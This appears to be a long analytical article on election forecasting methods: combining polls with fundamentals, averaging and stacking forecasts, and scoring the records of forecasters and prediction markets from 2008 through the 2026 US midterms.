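The updating formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a fundamentals forecast misses a state's vote by 3.9 points on average, as Hummel and Rothschild's did out of sample. That implies a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Suppose also that each poll has 400 respondents, the polls share an error of 1.5 points, and opinion moves by 0.3 points a day.

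| Polls available | Error using polls alone | Error after adding fundamentals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 poll, 100 days before the election | 4.2 points | 3.2 points | 24% |
| 20 polls, on the eve of the election | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 5% |

Even a mediocre fundamentals forecast is valuable when there is only one early poll, but it adds little to 20 late ones. This assumes that the fundamentals and the polls make independent errors and that the forecaster weights them correctly, which 538 failed to do in July 2024. A badly weighted prior can easily worsen a forecast by more than the 5% improvement available at the end of a campaign.

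Some elections have no polls at the level where parties win seats. Spain elects its 350 deputies in 52 provinces and territories, but most polls are national. In 2015 Podemos and Ciudadanos, which had none of the seats in the previous parliament, won 69 and 40 seats. Forecasters could not use past results to tell where these parties' voters lived.

*Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2019) uses large government surveys to estimate how people would vote based on their age, education and other characteristics. It divides the population into 8,424 groups, uses the census to work out the size of each group in each province, and simulates the vote and the seats in every province. It then gives more weight to the simulations whose national totals are close to the polls.

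The researchers deliberately kept the model's prior for the national vote fairly flat, so the polls largely determined each party's total while the survey model determined where its votes were. The combined model generally predicted the result better than the alternatives they tried, particularly for seats. The comparison covered only one election, and they chose the competing models themselves. But a forecaster with only national polls would also have had to assume something about the provinces to predict any seats.

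## Combining several models

A forecaster who can't tell whether a simple model or a complex one will do better can average the two. Suppose the polls give a candidate 52%, a fundamentals equation gives 49%, and the candidate wins 50%. The polls are 2 points too high and the equation is 1 point too low, but their average, 50.5%, is only half a point too high.

If the equation had given 51% instead, both forecasts would have been too high. Their average would have missed by 1.5 points, less than the polls but more than the equation alone. An average of several forecasts never misses by more than the mean of their individual misses, and it misses by less only when the result falls between some of them.

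Averaging a good forecast with a worse one can improve it if the two miss in opposite directions. If one is *a* points too high and the other is *b* points too low, the average misses by half the difference between *a* and *b*. This is smaller than the better forecast's miss as long as the worse forecast's miss is less than three times as large.

### When errors move together

Nobody knows beforehand which way each forecast will miss, but a forecaster can estimate how similar the errors tend to be. If *n* forecasts each have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, then

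standard deviation of the average = σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

The table uses a σ of 2 points.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 2 forecasts | Average of 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Averaging two forecasts with unrelated errors works slightly better than averaging ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. This is a problem for election forecasters, because most of them use the same polls.

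Correlation matters even more when the forecasts differ in quality. Averaging two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations of 2 and 3 points gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points if the errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation exceeds 0.25, the better forecast alone is more accurate than the average.

### Experts, polls and fundamentals

In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) tested averaging on 452 forecasts of the 2004 to 2016 presidential elections by 36 experts, mostly academic political scientists. He compared each forecast with that day's RealClearPolitics polling average. He also averaged five models that use only fundamentals, including those of Abramowitz, Fair and Hibbs.

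About 62% of the experts' forecasts differed from the polls in the right direction, but some went much too far, and 56% were less accurate than the polls.

| Forecast | Average miss in vote share |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 3.2 points |
| Typical expert | 1.6 points |
| Polls | 1.5 points |
| Expert and polls, averaged | 1.4 points |
| Expert, polls and fundamentals, averaged | 1.2 points |

The typical expert's error was 7% larger than the polls'. Averaging the two helped only a little, because experts and polls missed in the same direction in all four elections. Adding the fundamentals to the average made its error 24% smaller than the experts' and 19% smaller than the polls', even though the fundamentals were by far the least accurate of the three.

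On average in the 2016 election, experts overestimated Hillary Clinton's vote share by 1.7 points and polls overestimated it by 1.5. The last forecasts from the five fundamentals models ranged from 44.0% to 53.9%, and their average of 48.4% was 2.7 points too low. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, averaging the three leaves an error of only 0.2 points.

In 2012 the errors did not cancel, because the experts, the polls and the average of the models all underestimated Barack Obama's vote. PollyVote's *Celebrating 20 years of evidence-based election forecasting* reports that the experts and the polls both ended the campaign with Obama at 50.5%, while the five models averaged 49.3%. He won 52.0%. Adding the models to the experts and polls would have increased the error from 1.5 points to 1.9.

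The three-way average beat both the experts and the polls in 2004 and 2016, but not in 2008 or 2012. The fundamentals favoured Republicans too much in all four elections, so they offset the polls' error only when the polls favoured Democrats too much. The 452 forecasts cover only four results, so the 24% and 19% could be quite different after four more elections.

### PollyVote's record

The experts in Graefe's study were answering surveys for PollyVote, a project that has published combined forecasts since 2004. It averages the forecasts within each type of method, then gives each type equal weight. *Combining forecasts* (2014) explains that the founders had no strong evidence about which method would do best. It also cites a 1989 review of more than 200 papers, which found that more sophisticated weights rarely beat equal ones.

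Graefe reports that PollyVote missed the two-party vote by an average of 0.8 points over the last 100 days of the five campaigns from 2004 to 2020. Its best component, surveys asking citizens who they thought would win, missed by 1.2 points.

Some of PollyVote's claims about its record are too generous. It said its final 2012 forecast missed by 0.4 points, based on an early count that gave Obama 51.4%. He eventually received 52.0%, so the forecast missed by 1.0 point. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2016 American Presidential Election* (2016) said that PollyVote had always predicted the winner. But its main forecast is of the popular vote, which Clinton won in 2016 without becoming president.

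PollyVote's method has also changed. According to its *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, PollyVote combined four types of forecast in 2004 and 2008 and six by 2016. The project then regrouped those six into three and added naive forecasts, such as an even split of the vote, as a fourth. Its long record therefore comes from several related methods.

In October 2024, all four components overestimated Kamala Harris.

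| Component | Harris's two-party share | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 51.5% | 2.3 points |
| Expectations of experts, bettors and citizens | 51.2% | 2.0 points |
| Models | 50.4% | 1.2 points |
| Naive forecasts | 49.9% | 0.7 points |
| PollyVote | 50.8% | 1.6 points |

Every component of the PollyVote average overestimated Harris's vote, so their errors could not cancel out. Of the 30 individual forecasts behind the average, 27 were too high. PollyVote was still more accurate than 20 of the 30, but its error was twice as large as usual. It put her chances at 65% for the popular vote and 56% for the Electoral College. She lost both, so its Brier scores were 0.42 and 0.31, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored.

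Individual forecasts can have unequal weights even when each type of forecast is weighted equally. Brad Lockerbie's model, based on economic pessimism, predicted 49.1% for Harris. She received 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. His model had less than 1% of the weight in PollyVote because it was one of nine in a subgroup that made up a third of the models component. Grouping made little difference that year, though, since a plain average of all 30 forecasts would have given her 50.9%.

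It would have been hard to pick the best forecasts in advance. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on vote shares, had been PollyVote's most accurate component before 2012 but were among its worst for most of that campaign. In 2024 they missed by 4.2 points, more than any of the other 29 forecasts. The citizen surveys did well again, missing by 0.3 points. Forecasts that have been accurate sometimes stay accurate, but a few elections are not enough to show when they will.

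### How stacking chooses weights

Stacking replaces equal weights with ones learned from data. It scores each model on observations that the model has not seen, in four steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. Repeat this for every observation.
2. Choose trial weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, and use them to average the models' probabilities for each missing observation.
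3. Take the logarithm of each averaged probability and add them up. Adjust the weights until this total is as large as possible.
4. Use the final weights to mix the models' forecasts of new data.

In symbols, the weights *w* maximise

Σᵢ log(Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ,₋ᵢ)

where *p*ₖ,₋ᵢ is the probability that model *k* gives to observation *i* when fitted without it. Because stacking scores the mixture as a whole, a good model can get little weight if another model already provides the same information.

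*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) extends the method so that the weights can differ from state to state. Estimating each state's weights separately overfits where there are few polls, so this version gives the weights a prior that pulls them toward a shared national average. The fewer polls a state has, the closer its weights stay to that average.

### A test on the 2016 polls

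Yao and colleagues tried this on the 2016 campaign with eight models. One was Abramowitz's fundamentals model, and another was the model that *The Economist* used in 2020. The other six were variants of *The Economist*'s model:

- without the fundamentals prior
- with a different rule for how opinion drifts
- without corrections for interview method, type of voter sampled and nonresponse
- with a stock market index added
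- without any of the terms for bias shared by polls
- without the structure that lets states learn from one another

They repeatedly predicted the following week's polls, using the previous four weeks to set the weights. The state-varying weights with a shared prior gave the best predictions overall. A single national set of weights came next, followed by separate weights for each state, and picking only the best model came last. The advantage was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce. As more polls arrived, the models' predictions became more alike and the choice of weights mattered less.

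In states with few polls, one national set of weights did about as well as the more complex method, while separate weights for each state were unstable. Separate weights worked well in Florida and North Carolina near Election Day, when both states had plenty of polls.

The test measured how well the models predicted polls, not the election result. If all the polls overstate Clinton's support by 2 points, a model that repeats that error will score better than one that predicts the actual vote. So we can't use the results to decide how much weight to give the fundamentals as protection against shared polling error. Yao and colleagues also did not compare their learned weights with equal weights.

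### FiftyPlusOne's three forecasts

In August 2026, the polling website FiftyPlusOne published a much larger combined forecast for that year's congressional elections. Its designer, G. Elliott Morris, had also built 538's 2024 model. The new model makes three forecasts for each of the 435 House and 35 Senate races, based on polls, fundamentals and expert ratings.

Most House districts never have a public poll. For those districts, the model uses past presidential voting and the generic ballot, a national survey question about which party people will support for Congress, to estimate what a poll would show. It then adds a swing toward the party that does not hold the presidency, which in 2026 was the Democrats. In the seven midterms from 1998 to 2022, that swing averaged 3 points of margin over the whole campaign and 1.7 points from July 30 onward.

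A 5-point Democratic lead at the end of July therefore became an expected lead of 6.7 points. FiftyPlusOne puts the margin of error for this prediction at about 4 points. If that is a 95% interval, there was about a 1-in-5 chance that opinion would move toward the Republicans instead.

The fundamentals forecast uses five predictors: the seat's presidential voting, incumbency, the candidates' experience, their fundraising, and how incumbents have done compared with their party's usual vote in the seat. The predictors' coefficients follow a random walk from one election to the next. Incumbency, for example, helps candidates less than it used to, and a fixed coefficient would average today's small advantage with the larger one of earlier years. But letting the coefficients change means that older elections provide less information about their current values, so the forecast is less certain.

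The third forecast takes the ratings of three expert handicappers, which range from safe Democratic to safe Republican, and converts them into expected margins. The experts tend to react slowly. In the last five midterms, seats they still rated as toss-ups 180 days before the election ended up about 5 points in favour of the party out of power. The model therefore adjusts its forecasts for close seats toward the current national polls, and makes smaller adjustments as the election approaches.

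### How FiftyPlusOne combines them

FiftyPlusOne weights its component forecasts mainly by how uncertain each one is in each seat, although it calls this approach stacking. The polls gain weight as surveys accumulate and the election approaches, as they do in the formula for updating a prior with polls. In a typical House forecast, the fundamentals have the most weight four months before Election Day. By Election Day, the forecast is about 50% polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings.

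Morris also adjusted the weights by hand. For instance, fundamentals and ratings get less weight in Senate races without an incumbent, and polls get more weight in heavily polled races where they differ greatly from the fundamentals and ratings.

Weights based only on uncertainty can be wrong when the forecasts share information, as these do. The earlier forecasts have standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, weighting by precision gives the better forecast 69% of the weight, but the best weight is 86%. The precision weights raise the combined standard deviation only slightly, from 1.96 points to 2.01. Using the better forecast alone would give 2.00, so combining forecasts that overlap this much gains very little.

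FiftyPlusOne left out prediction markets because traders already use statistical forecasts. Adding market prices would partly feed the model's own output back into it.

### Learning from the model's past errors

To decide how uncertain the combined forecast should be, FiftyPlusOne ran the system on every congressional election from 2006 to 2024 and recorded its error in each seat each week. This produced about 100,000 errors, which a further model separates into layers:

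- a national error shared by every race
- separate errors for the House and the Senate
- regional errors
- state errors, for House races
- errors shared by House districts with similar populations
- an error for each individual race

Each layer of error has its own standard deviation, made up of an election-eve level and an amount that grows with the square root of the days remaining. The individual error is larger when a race has few polls or when the three forecasts disagree. The adjustment for disagreement addresses a weakness of the basic updating formula, which gives the same uncertainty whether or not its sources agree. The model then runs 40,000 simulations, drawing errors from every layer.

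The 100,000 errors come from only ten election years, so they include only ten national errors, however many seats there are. FiftyPlusOne therefore uses a *t* distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are training elections, acknowledging that "we have only watched about ten elections actually happen". By a standard result, if errors are normal and centred on zero, and a forecaster estimates their spread from *n* of them, the next error divided by that estimate follows a *t* distribution with *n* degrees of freedom.

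Under a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the chance of an error more than three times the estimated spread is 1.3%, compared with 0.3% under a normal curve. This makes a large national miss about five times as likely, which seems sensible with so few past elections to go on. The argument is weaker for errors in individual races, because the model is based on thousands of those.

### What the back-test shows

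FiftyPlusOne tested the whole system using only the information available at the date of each forecast. For a forecast dated July 2018, it used the polls, ratings and fundraising reports published by then, and estimated the coefficients, weights and errors from earlier elections.

| Chamber | Forecasts | Favourite won | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 2016 to 2024 | 1,959 | 96.2% | 0.029 |
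| Senate, 2016 to 2024 | 170 | 95.3% | 0.049 |

Most seats are safe, and almost any sensible method would get them right, so these excellent numbers are weak evidence of the model's skill. Its record in races where the favourite had at least a 65% chance is a better sign, since it got only eight of those wrong in the House and none in the Senate. Its forecasts were also a little too cautious, as candidates it gave a 75% chance won about 82% of the time.

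The back-test excludes later results from its calculations, but Morris already knew those results when he designed the model. He knew, for example, that giving more weight to polls in heavily polled races would have helped predict Democratic Senate victories in Republican states in 2012. He also left out special elections because he had found that they were no longer useful after 2018. FiftyPlusOne accepts that only future elections can properly test the model, and the 2026 elections were the first.

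### Whether learned weights beat equal ones

A small example shows how unreliable learned weights can be. Suppose one model always gives the favourite an 80% chance and another always says 50%. If favourites won a fraction *f* of past elections, stacking gives the 80% model a weight of

(*f* − 0.5) / 0.3

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. After ten elections, that weight is 33% if six favourites won, 67% if seven did and 100% if eight did. A single result changes it by a third.

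Suppose favourites really win 70% of the time, so the right weight is 67%. A weight estimated from ten elections would still be zero 15% of the time and 100% another 38% of the time. The table shows how much each method adds to the expected Brier score, compared with knowing the true chance.

| How often favourites really win | Equal weights | Weights learned from ten elections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.023 | 0.012 |
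| 70% | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 80% | 0.023 | 0.008 |

Equal weights do better than learned weights when both models are useful, and worse when one model should get all the weight. In the middle row, stacking would need about 80 elections to match equal weights, which is more than three centuries of presidential elections. Equal weights are therefore the safer choice for models of similar quality.

State races provide more data, as long as the forecaster doesn't try to estimate too much from them. In *Combining forecasts for elections*, Rothschild (2015) used 202 presidential and Senate races from 2004 to 2010 to learn how to combine polls, fundamentals and prediction markets. The three had about equal weight 130 days before the election. The weight on fundamentals then fell to zero by Election Day, leaving an average of polls and markets. The combined forecast did well in 2012, a year he had not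 used to fit the weights.

Rothschild made the weights change linearly over time, because letting them vary freely from day to day overfitted the data. He also used the same weights for presidential and Senate races, since he had only two presidential elections to learn from. He found that polls become more useful as the election approaches. This pattern has an obvious explanation and appears in many races, so a forecaster has much more reason to trust it than a weight that depends on which of two similar models happened to do better in the last few elections.

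## The record from 2008 to 2026

Forecasters have published odds for every presidential election since 2008 and for hundreds of congressional races in 2026. The first table compares final presidential forecasts from well-known forecasters with averages of models that rely on fundamentals. Grimmer and colleagues graded the vote-share forecasts for 2008 to 2020. The letter after each error shows which party the forecast overestimated.

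The 2012 odds come from a list of that year's final forecasts, and most of the 2016 odds come from BuzzFeed News. Silver's 2024 figure comes from *Will Nate Silver out-predict his forecast in the 2026 elections?*, a question page on a prediction site. The Brier scores are calculated from the odds. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

| Year | Forecaster | Use of fundamentals by the end | Chance given to the winner | Brier score | Error in two-party vote |
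|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | FiveThirtyEight | Little | – | – | 0.2 (D) |
| 2008 | Princeton | None | – | – | 0.3 (D) |
| 2008 | Average of 16 models | Heavy | – | – | 2.1 (R) |
| 2012 | FiveThirtyEight | Little | 90.9% | 0.008 | 0.7 (R) |
| 2012 | Princeton | None | 100% | 0.000 | 0.9 (R) |
| 2012 | Linzer | Some | 99% | 0.000 | – |
| 2012 | Average of 12 models | Heavy | – | – | 1.3 (R) |
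| 2016 | FiveThirtyEight | None or little | 28–29% | 0.50–0.52 | 0.8 (D) |
| 2016 | Princeton | None | 1% or less | 0.98 or more | 0.9 (D) |
| 2016 | Average of 10 models | Heavy | – | – | 0.6 (R) |
| 2020 | FiveThirtyEight | Little | 89% | 0.012 | 1.8 (D) |
| 2020 | *The Economist* | Some | 95% (October) | 0.003 | 2.1 (D) |
| 2020 | Princeton | None | – | – | 0.4 (D) |
| 2020 | Average of 10 models | Heavy | – | – | 0.1 (R) |
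| 2024 | Silver | Little | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| 2024 | PollyVote | Some | 44% (October) | 0.31 | 1.6 (D) |

In 2016 FiveThirtyEight and Princeton missed the vote by almost the same amount, but their odds were far apart because they allowed for very different amounts of polling error shared across states. State-level Brier scores barely reflect this difference, with most of the well-known 2016 forecasts scoring between 0.07 and 0.08. The score is calculated for each state separately, so it doesn't penalise a forecaster who wrongly treats the states' errors as independent.

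*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) independently evaluates FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts for 2020. One test adds up the underdog's chance of winning each of the 56 contests to get the number of wrong calls expected if the odds are right, then compares that with the actual number. For the closest states, the paper also accounts for pairs that tend to vote alike, based on how often both states chose the same party from 1976 to 2016.

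FiveThirtyEight picked winners very well, even in the nine states most likely to decide the election. It modestly underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote, but by more than chance would explain. RealClearPolitics's plain averages also did surprisingly well. FiveThirtyEight corrects for pollsters' past leanings, but its error shows that those corrections did not remove all of the bias that polls shared.

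### Fundamentals against polls

Grimmer and colleagues compared the two main approaches by their vote-share errors. The first two rows below follow their comparison. The third shows the error after averaging the poll-based forecasts within each year.

| Average error in vote share | 2008 and 2012 | 2016 and 2020 | All four elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the fundamentals forecasts | 1.7 points | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
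| Individual poll-based forecasts | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Average of the poll-based forecasts | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

(The paper's caption puts the poll-based error for 2008 and 2012 below 0.1 points, but the figures in its own table average 0.5.)

Polls were closer to the result in the first two elections and fundamentals in the next two, so they were about equally accurate overall. That is impressive for the fundamentals forecasters, who published weeks or months before the vote, while the poll-based figures are the last ones before each election.

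However, the comparison sets an average of ten or more fundamentals forecasts against single poll-based ones. Averaging helps the fundamentals forecasts because they err in different directions. It hardly helps the poll-based forecasts, as the third row shows, because they all missed in the same direction each year. Someone who relied on a single fundamentals model could have done much worse than the average.

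The average error also depends on which models are included. For 2016, Grimmer and colleagues' average of ten forecasts was 0.6 points too low for Hillary Clinton, while the five fundamentals models in Graefe's study averaged 2.7 points too low.

The tie also covers only the period in which the fundamentals forecasts did best, because Grimmer and colleagues list no poll-based forecasts for the four elections from 1992 to 2004. In those elections, the average of the fundamentals forecasts missed by 3.4, 1.4, 5.0 and 2.9 points. The mean of these errors, 3.2 points, is three times the error for 2008 to 2020.

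### What even odds showed in 2024

Silver's final forecast in 2024 gave Kamala Harris a 50.015% chance of winning. A forecast that close to even gets a Brier score of about 0.25 whoever wins, so the result is almost no evidence of whether those odds were right. Trump won, so the forecast scored worse than any that favoured him and better than any that favoured Harris more strongly, such as PollyVote's, which gave her 56%.

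Trump won all seven of the main swing states in 2024, by margins ranging from 0.9 points in Wisconsin to 5.5 in Arizona. If each state had been an independent coin toss, his chance of winning all seven would have been under 1% (1 in 128). If every pair had a correlation of 0.8, it would have been 26%. The sweep is therefore compatible with even odds, but it is strong evidence against a model that treats close states as independent.

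Harris would have reached exactly 270 electoral votes in 2024 by adding Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to the states she won. Her largest loss among the three was 1.7 points, in Pennsylvania, so a shift of 0.9 points of vote share from Trump to her in each state would have been enough. If state polls share an error in vote share with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a race tied in the polls should end at least 0.9 points from a tie more than half the time. The outcome fits even odds well, but it would also fit a 60% chance for Trump, and the margins can't show which forecast was better.

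In 2024, a forecast could give reasonable odds while overestimating Harris's popular vote. A calculation on Gelman's blog three days before the election matched even odds to an expected 51.6% of the two-party vote for Harris. She received 49.2%, so a forecast with even odds would have overestimated her share by 2.4 points. It would also have assumed that she needed 51.6% to win the Electoral College, although with a uniform swing she would have won with about 50.1%. The second error offset more than half of the first, which kept the odds reasonable.

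### Prediction markets in presidential years

Prediction markets produce odds without a published model. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins implies a 60% chance of victory when it trades at 60 cents. Traders can use polls, fundamentals, other people's forecasts and hunches, so nobody can work out what prior a price contains.

The evidence from 2008 and 2012 is mixed. The 2023 evaluation of FiveThirtyEight cites two studies that compared polls with markets. David Rothschild found that FiveThirtyEight beat the markets in 2008, but that its advantage disappeared once he corrected the market prices for bias. Arnesen and Bergfjord found that market odds for 2008 and 2012 were closer to the results than probabilities based on polls. These findings are compatible because converting polls into probabilities requires assumptions about error and drift, and FiveThirtyEight's assumptions may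 have been better than the ones Arnesen and Bergfjord used.

Fortune (2026) reports that prediction markets' credibility surged around the 2024 election, when the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi won wide praise. But that praise depended on the result of one close race. A market that gave Trump a 60% chance would have scored 0.16, clearly better than the 0.25 for even odds. If he had narrowly lost, the same price would have scored 0.36. And at least one market did poorly that year, as the Iowa Electronic Markets did worse than any other forecast in PollyVote's average.

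In August 2026 Kalshi's traders gave a candidate in Wisconsin a 95% chance of winning, and she lost, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the price had still left the underdog about one chance in 20. He was right that a single upset doesn't discredit a forecast, but a single success in 2024 is also too little evidence to establish one. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), also counted elections in Brazil and Serbia among that year's surprises. This list leaves out the favourites who won, so it can't show how often markets are wrong.

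### The 2026 congressional forecasts

Democrats needed 218 House seats for a majority and a net gain of four seats to control the Senate in the November 2026 elections. A month before the vote, forecasters favored them to win both chambers but disagreed on the odds. Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) lists Silver's odds of a Democratic win as 93% for the House and 71% for the Senate, FiftyPlusOne's as 99% and 72%, and Decision Desk HQ's as 75% and 54%.

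The final odds were closer together, at least for the House. Morris (2026) graded them two days after the election in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. His own model was among those he graded, but anyone can check the scores by squaring the gap between each forecast's odds and the result.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Brier score | Democrats win the Senate | Brier score |
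|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| *The Economist* | 93% | 0.005 | about 50% | 0.13–0.23 |
| Split Ticket | 92% | 0.006 | – | – |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | – | 0.13–0.23 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | – | 0.13–0.23 |

Democrats won both chambers easily. Morris said they were on course to win 255 to 260 House seats. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, reports that the last Senate result brought their total to 56 seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party.

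Thomas Miller, a data scientist at Northwestern University, built a Senate model from market prices. On October 27 it predicted that Democrats would flip five seats (Tully, 2026, *Top data scientist sees Republican Senate chances rise slightly*). Four days later it gave Republicans one chance in six of keeping control (Tully, 2026, *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model*). That forecast scores 0.028, slightly better than any in the table. Democrats made a net gain of nine seats, not five, but the score covers only which party won control.

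### The size of the miss

The polls underestimated Democrats in the 2026 midterms. RealClearPolitics's final average had them ahead by 8.9 points in the House vote (Stanton, *Who will win the midterms?*, 2026), but early counts pointed to a win of about 13 to 14 points (Morris, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*, 2026). The polls therefore missed the lead by 4 to 5 points, or each party's share by more than 2. In 2022 the same average missed the lead by only 0.3 points.

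The error makes the House scores look less impressive. In *US midterms 2026*, Fisher (2026) notes that two models, FiftyPlusOne's and a Harvard and Caltech team's, estimated that Democrats needed to win the vote by about 4 points to take half the seats. He also reports an expected lead of 8.8 points, similar to other major forecasters' average. Assuming every forecaster used those two figures, each forecaster's odds imply a standard deviation for the lead.

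| Forecaster | Chance of winning the House | Implied standard deviation of the lead | Chance of a miss of 4.7 points or more, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 2.3 points | 4% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 2.7 points | 9% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 3.9 points | 23% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 4.8 points | 33% |

On this rough calculation, the forecaster with the best Brier score gave a miss this large the lowest probability. The error happened to increase its favourite's winning margin. An equal error the other way would have left Democrats with a lead of about 4 points, just enough to make the House a toss-up. The percentages are approximate because the forecasters' actual expected leads and thresholds differed somewhat.

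On the morning of the election, Morris gave Democrats a 99% chance of winning the House. He argued that polls had never missed by enough to save the Republican majority, according to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), which quotes his reasoning. By the figures above, the polls would have had to overstate the Democratic lead by nearly 5 points for Republicans to keep the majority, and they instead understated it by about that much. In 2020 they had overstated it by about 4 points, when Democrats led by around 7 and won by 3. The lack of a 5-point miss in past elections is therefore weak evidence that one is nearly impossible.

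Morris's Senate forecast depended heavily on which past elections he used to gauge polling error. Political Wire quotes his estimate that Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls erred as they did in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50 if they erred as in recent presidential years. Fifty seats would not have given Democrats control, because the Republican vice president breaks ties. His median forecast was 53, and Democrats won 56, more than in either scenario.

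The polls moved toward the party out of power, a historical pattern that FiftyPlusOne had assumed would hold. But at the end of July its model forecast a final lead of 6.7 points, and RealClearPolitics's average reached nearly 9 points. No prior based on a typical midterm could have predicted the additional shift.

Some polls came much closer. Two weeks before the election, a survey Morris runs with the firm Verasight had Democrats ahead by 12 points among likely voters and by 14 among people who said they would definitely vote. The gap suggests that assumptions about turnout caused at least part of the shared error, though one survey can't establish that.

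### Scoring individual races

Control of the two chambers provides only two outcomes, so forecasters also grade individual races. Morris compared eight forecasters and the betting markets on six measures of accuracy and ranked his own model, FiftyPlusOne, second overall, behind Silver Bulletin. Over the last 95 days, FiftyPlusOne's odds for control of each chamber were more accurate than Kalshi's every day. They were also more accurate than Polymarket's on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House.

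FiftyPlusOne's 95 daily successes against the markets all depend on one election result. It gave Democrats a higher chance than the markets did each day, and Democrats won the Senate. If Republicans had kept it, the same forecasts would have done worse than the markets on all 95 days. The average gap was also modest. From late May, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate, compared with 52% on Polymarket and 51% on Kalshi.

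The race-by-race comparison is a little more informative because it covers many results. In Senate races, FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on 94 days and Polymarket on 92. In House races, the markets did slightly better for much of the summer, but the model overtook them in the autumn.

A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day, as the forecasts and polls became outdated. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that the analysis covered only individual races and found his model the most accurate over the whole campaign. He accepts that the markets were more accurate in the final days.

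That concession from an interested party makes the late advantage more believable. Morris's other claims should be treated more cautiously. In the same post, he says FiftyPlusOne had the best record on vote shares and chamber control in both the House and the Senate, but his scores from the day before put Silver Bulletin ahead on Senate control.

*Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that the markets largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But it compares the markets with polls, not with models that adjust polls and add other evidence. A few key races are also a selective sample, particularly in a year when the polls underestimated one party almost everywhere.

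Most congressional markets were also very small. *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, August 2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's races and found that 87% held less than $10,000. Ten accounts were responsible for 17% of all congressional betting on Polymarket. A price in such a market may reflect the opinion of a few people, so the markets' good summer record in House races is surprising. That record may be good because most seats are safe, and pricing a safe seat takes little knowledge.

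### Good Judgment's Senate comparison

People without a formal model also competed with the markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people with strong forecasting records, whom it calls Superforecasters. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their odds for 16 races with Polymarket's prices on the day before the election. It reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the Superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that Mary Peltola would win Alaska, as she did.

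| State won by the Democrat | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Effect on the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The last column shows how much each state added to Polymarket's disadvantage. The total gap over 16 races was about 0.24, and two fifths of it came from Iowa. Iowa was the only race in which Polymarket and the Superforecasters favoured different candidates, and the Superforecasters gave theirs only a 52% chance. Their forecasts were closer, but a slightly different result in Iowa would have removed most of their lead.

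Good Judgment also published what the scores would be if Peltola lost, 0.108 and 0.130. The differences imply that the Superforecasters gave her about a 68% chance of winning and Polymarket about 73%. Polymarket was closer to the outcome in her race and in Maine and Nebraska.

In all five states in the table, the Superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket that the Democrat would win, and the Democrat won. The Superforecasters may have understood each race better, or they may have expected a better national result for Democrats, in which case the five states reflect one good judgment instead of five. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

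Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters predict the same races on the same date. FiftyPlusOne's score of 0.049 in its Senate back-test is much better than the Superforecasters' scores, but the back-test includes many safe seats, while Good Judgment scored a group of races with many close contests. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Superforecasters were less accurate.

A game run by the website Call the Map met the first of those conditions. Readers submitted 54 sets of predictions for 489 races, and Call the Map's *Prediction game results* gives provisional scores for 473 of those races. The site's own forecast picked 442 winners, or 93%, and missed the margin in close races by 6.2 points on average. The average reader picked 85% of winners. But when the site averaged all the readers' margins into a single set of predictions, that set scored 225 points in the game, and the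 site's forecast scored 218.

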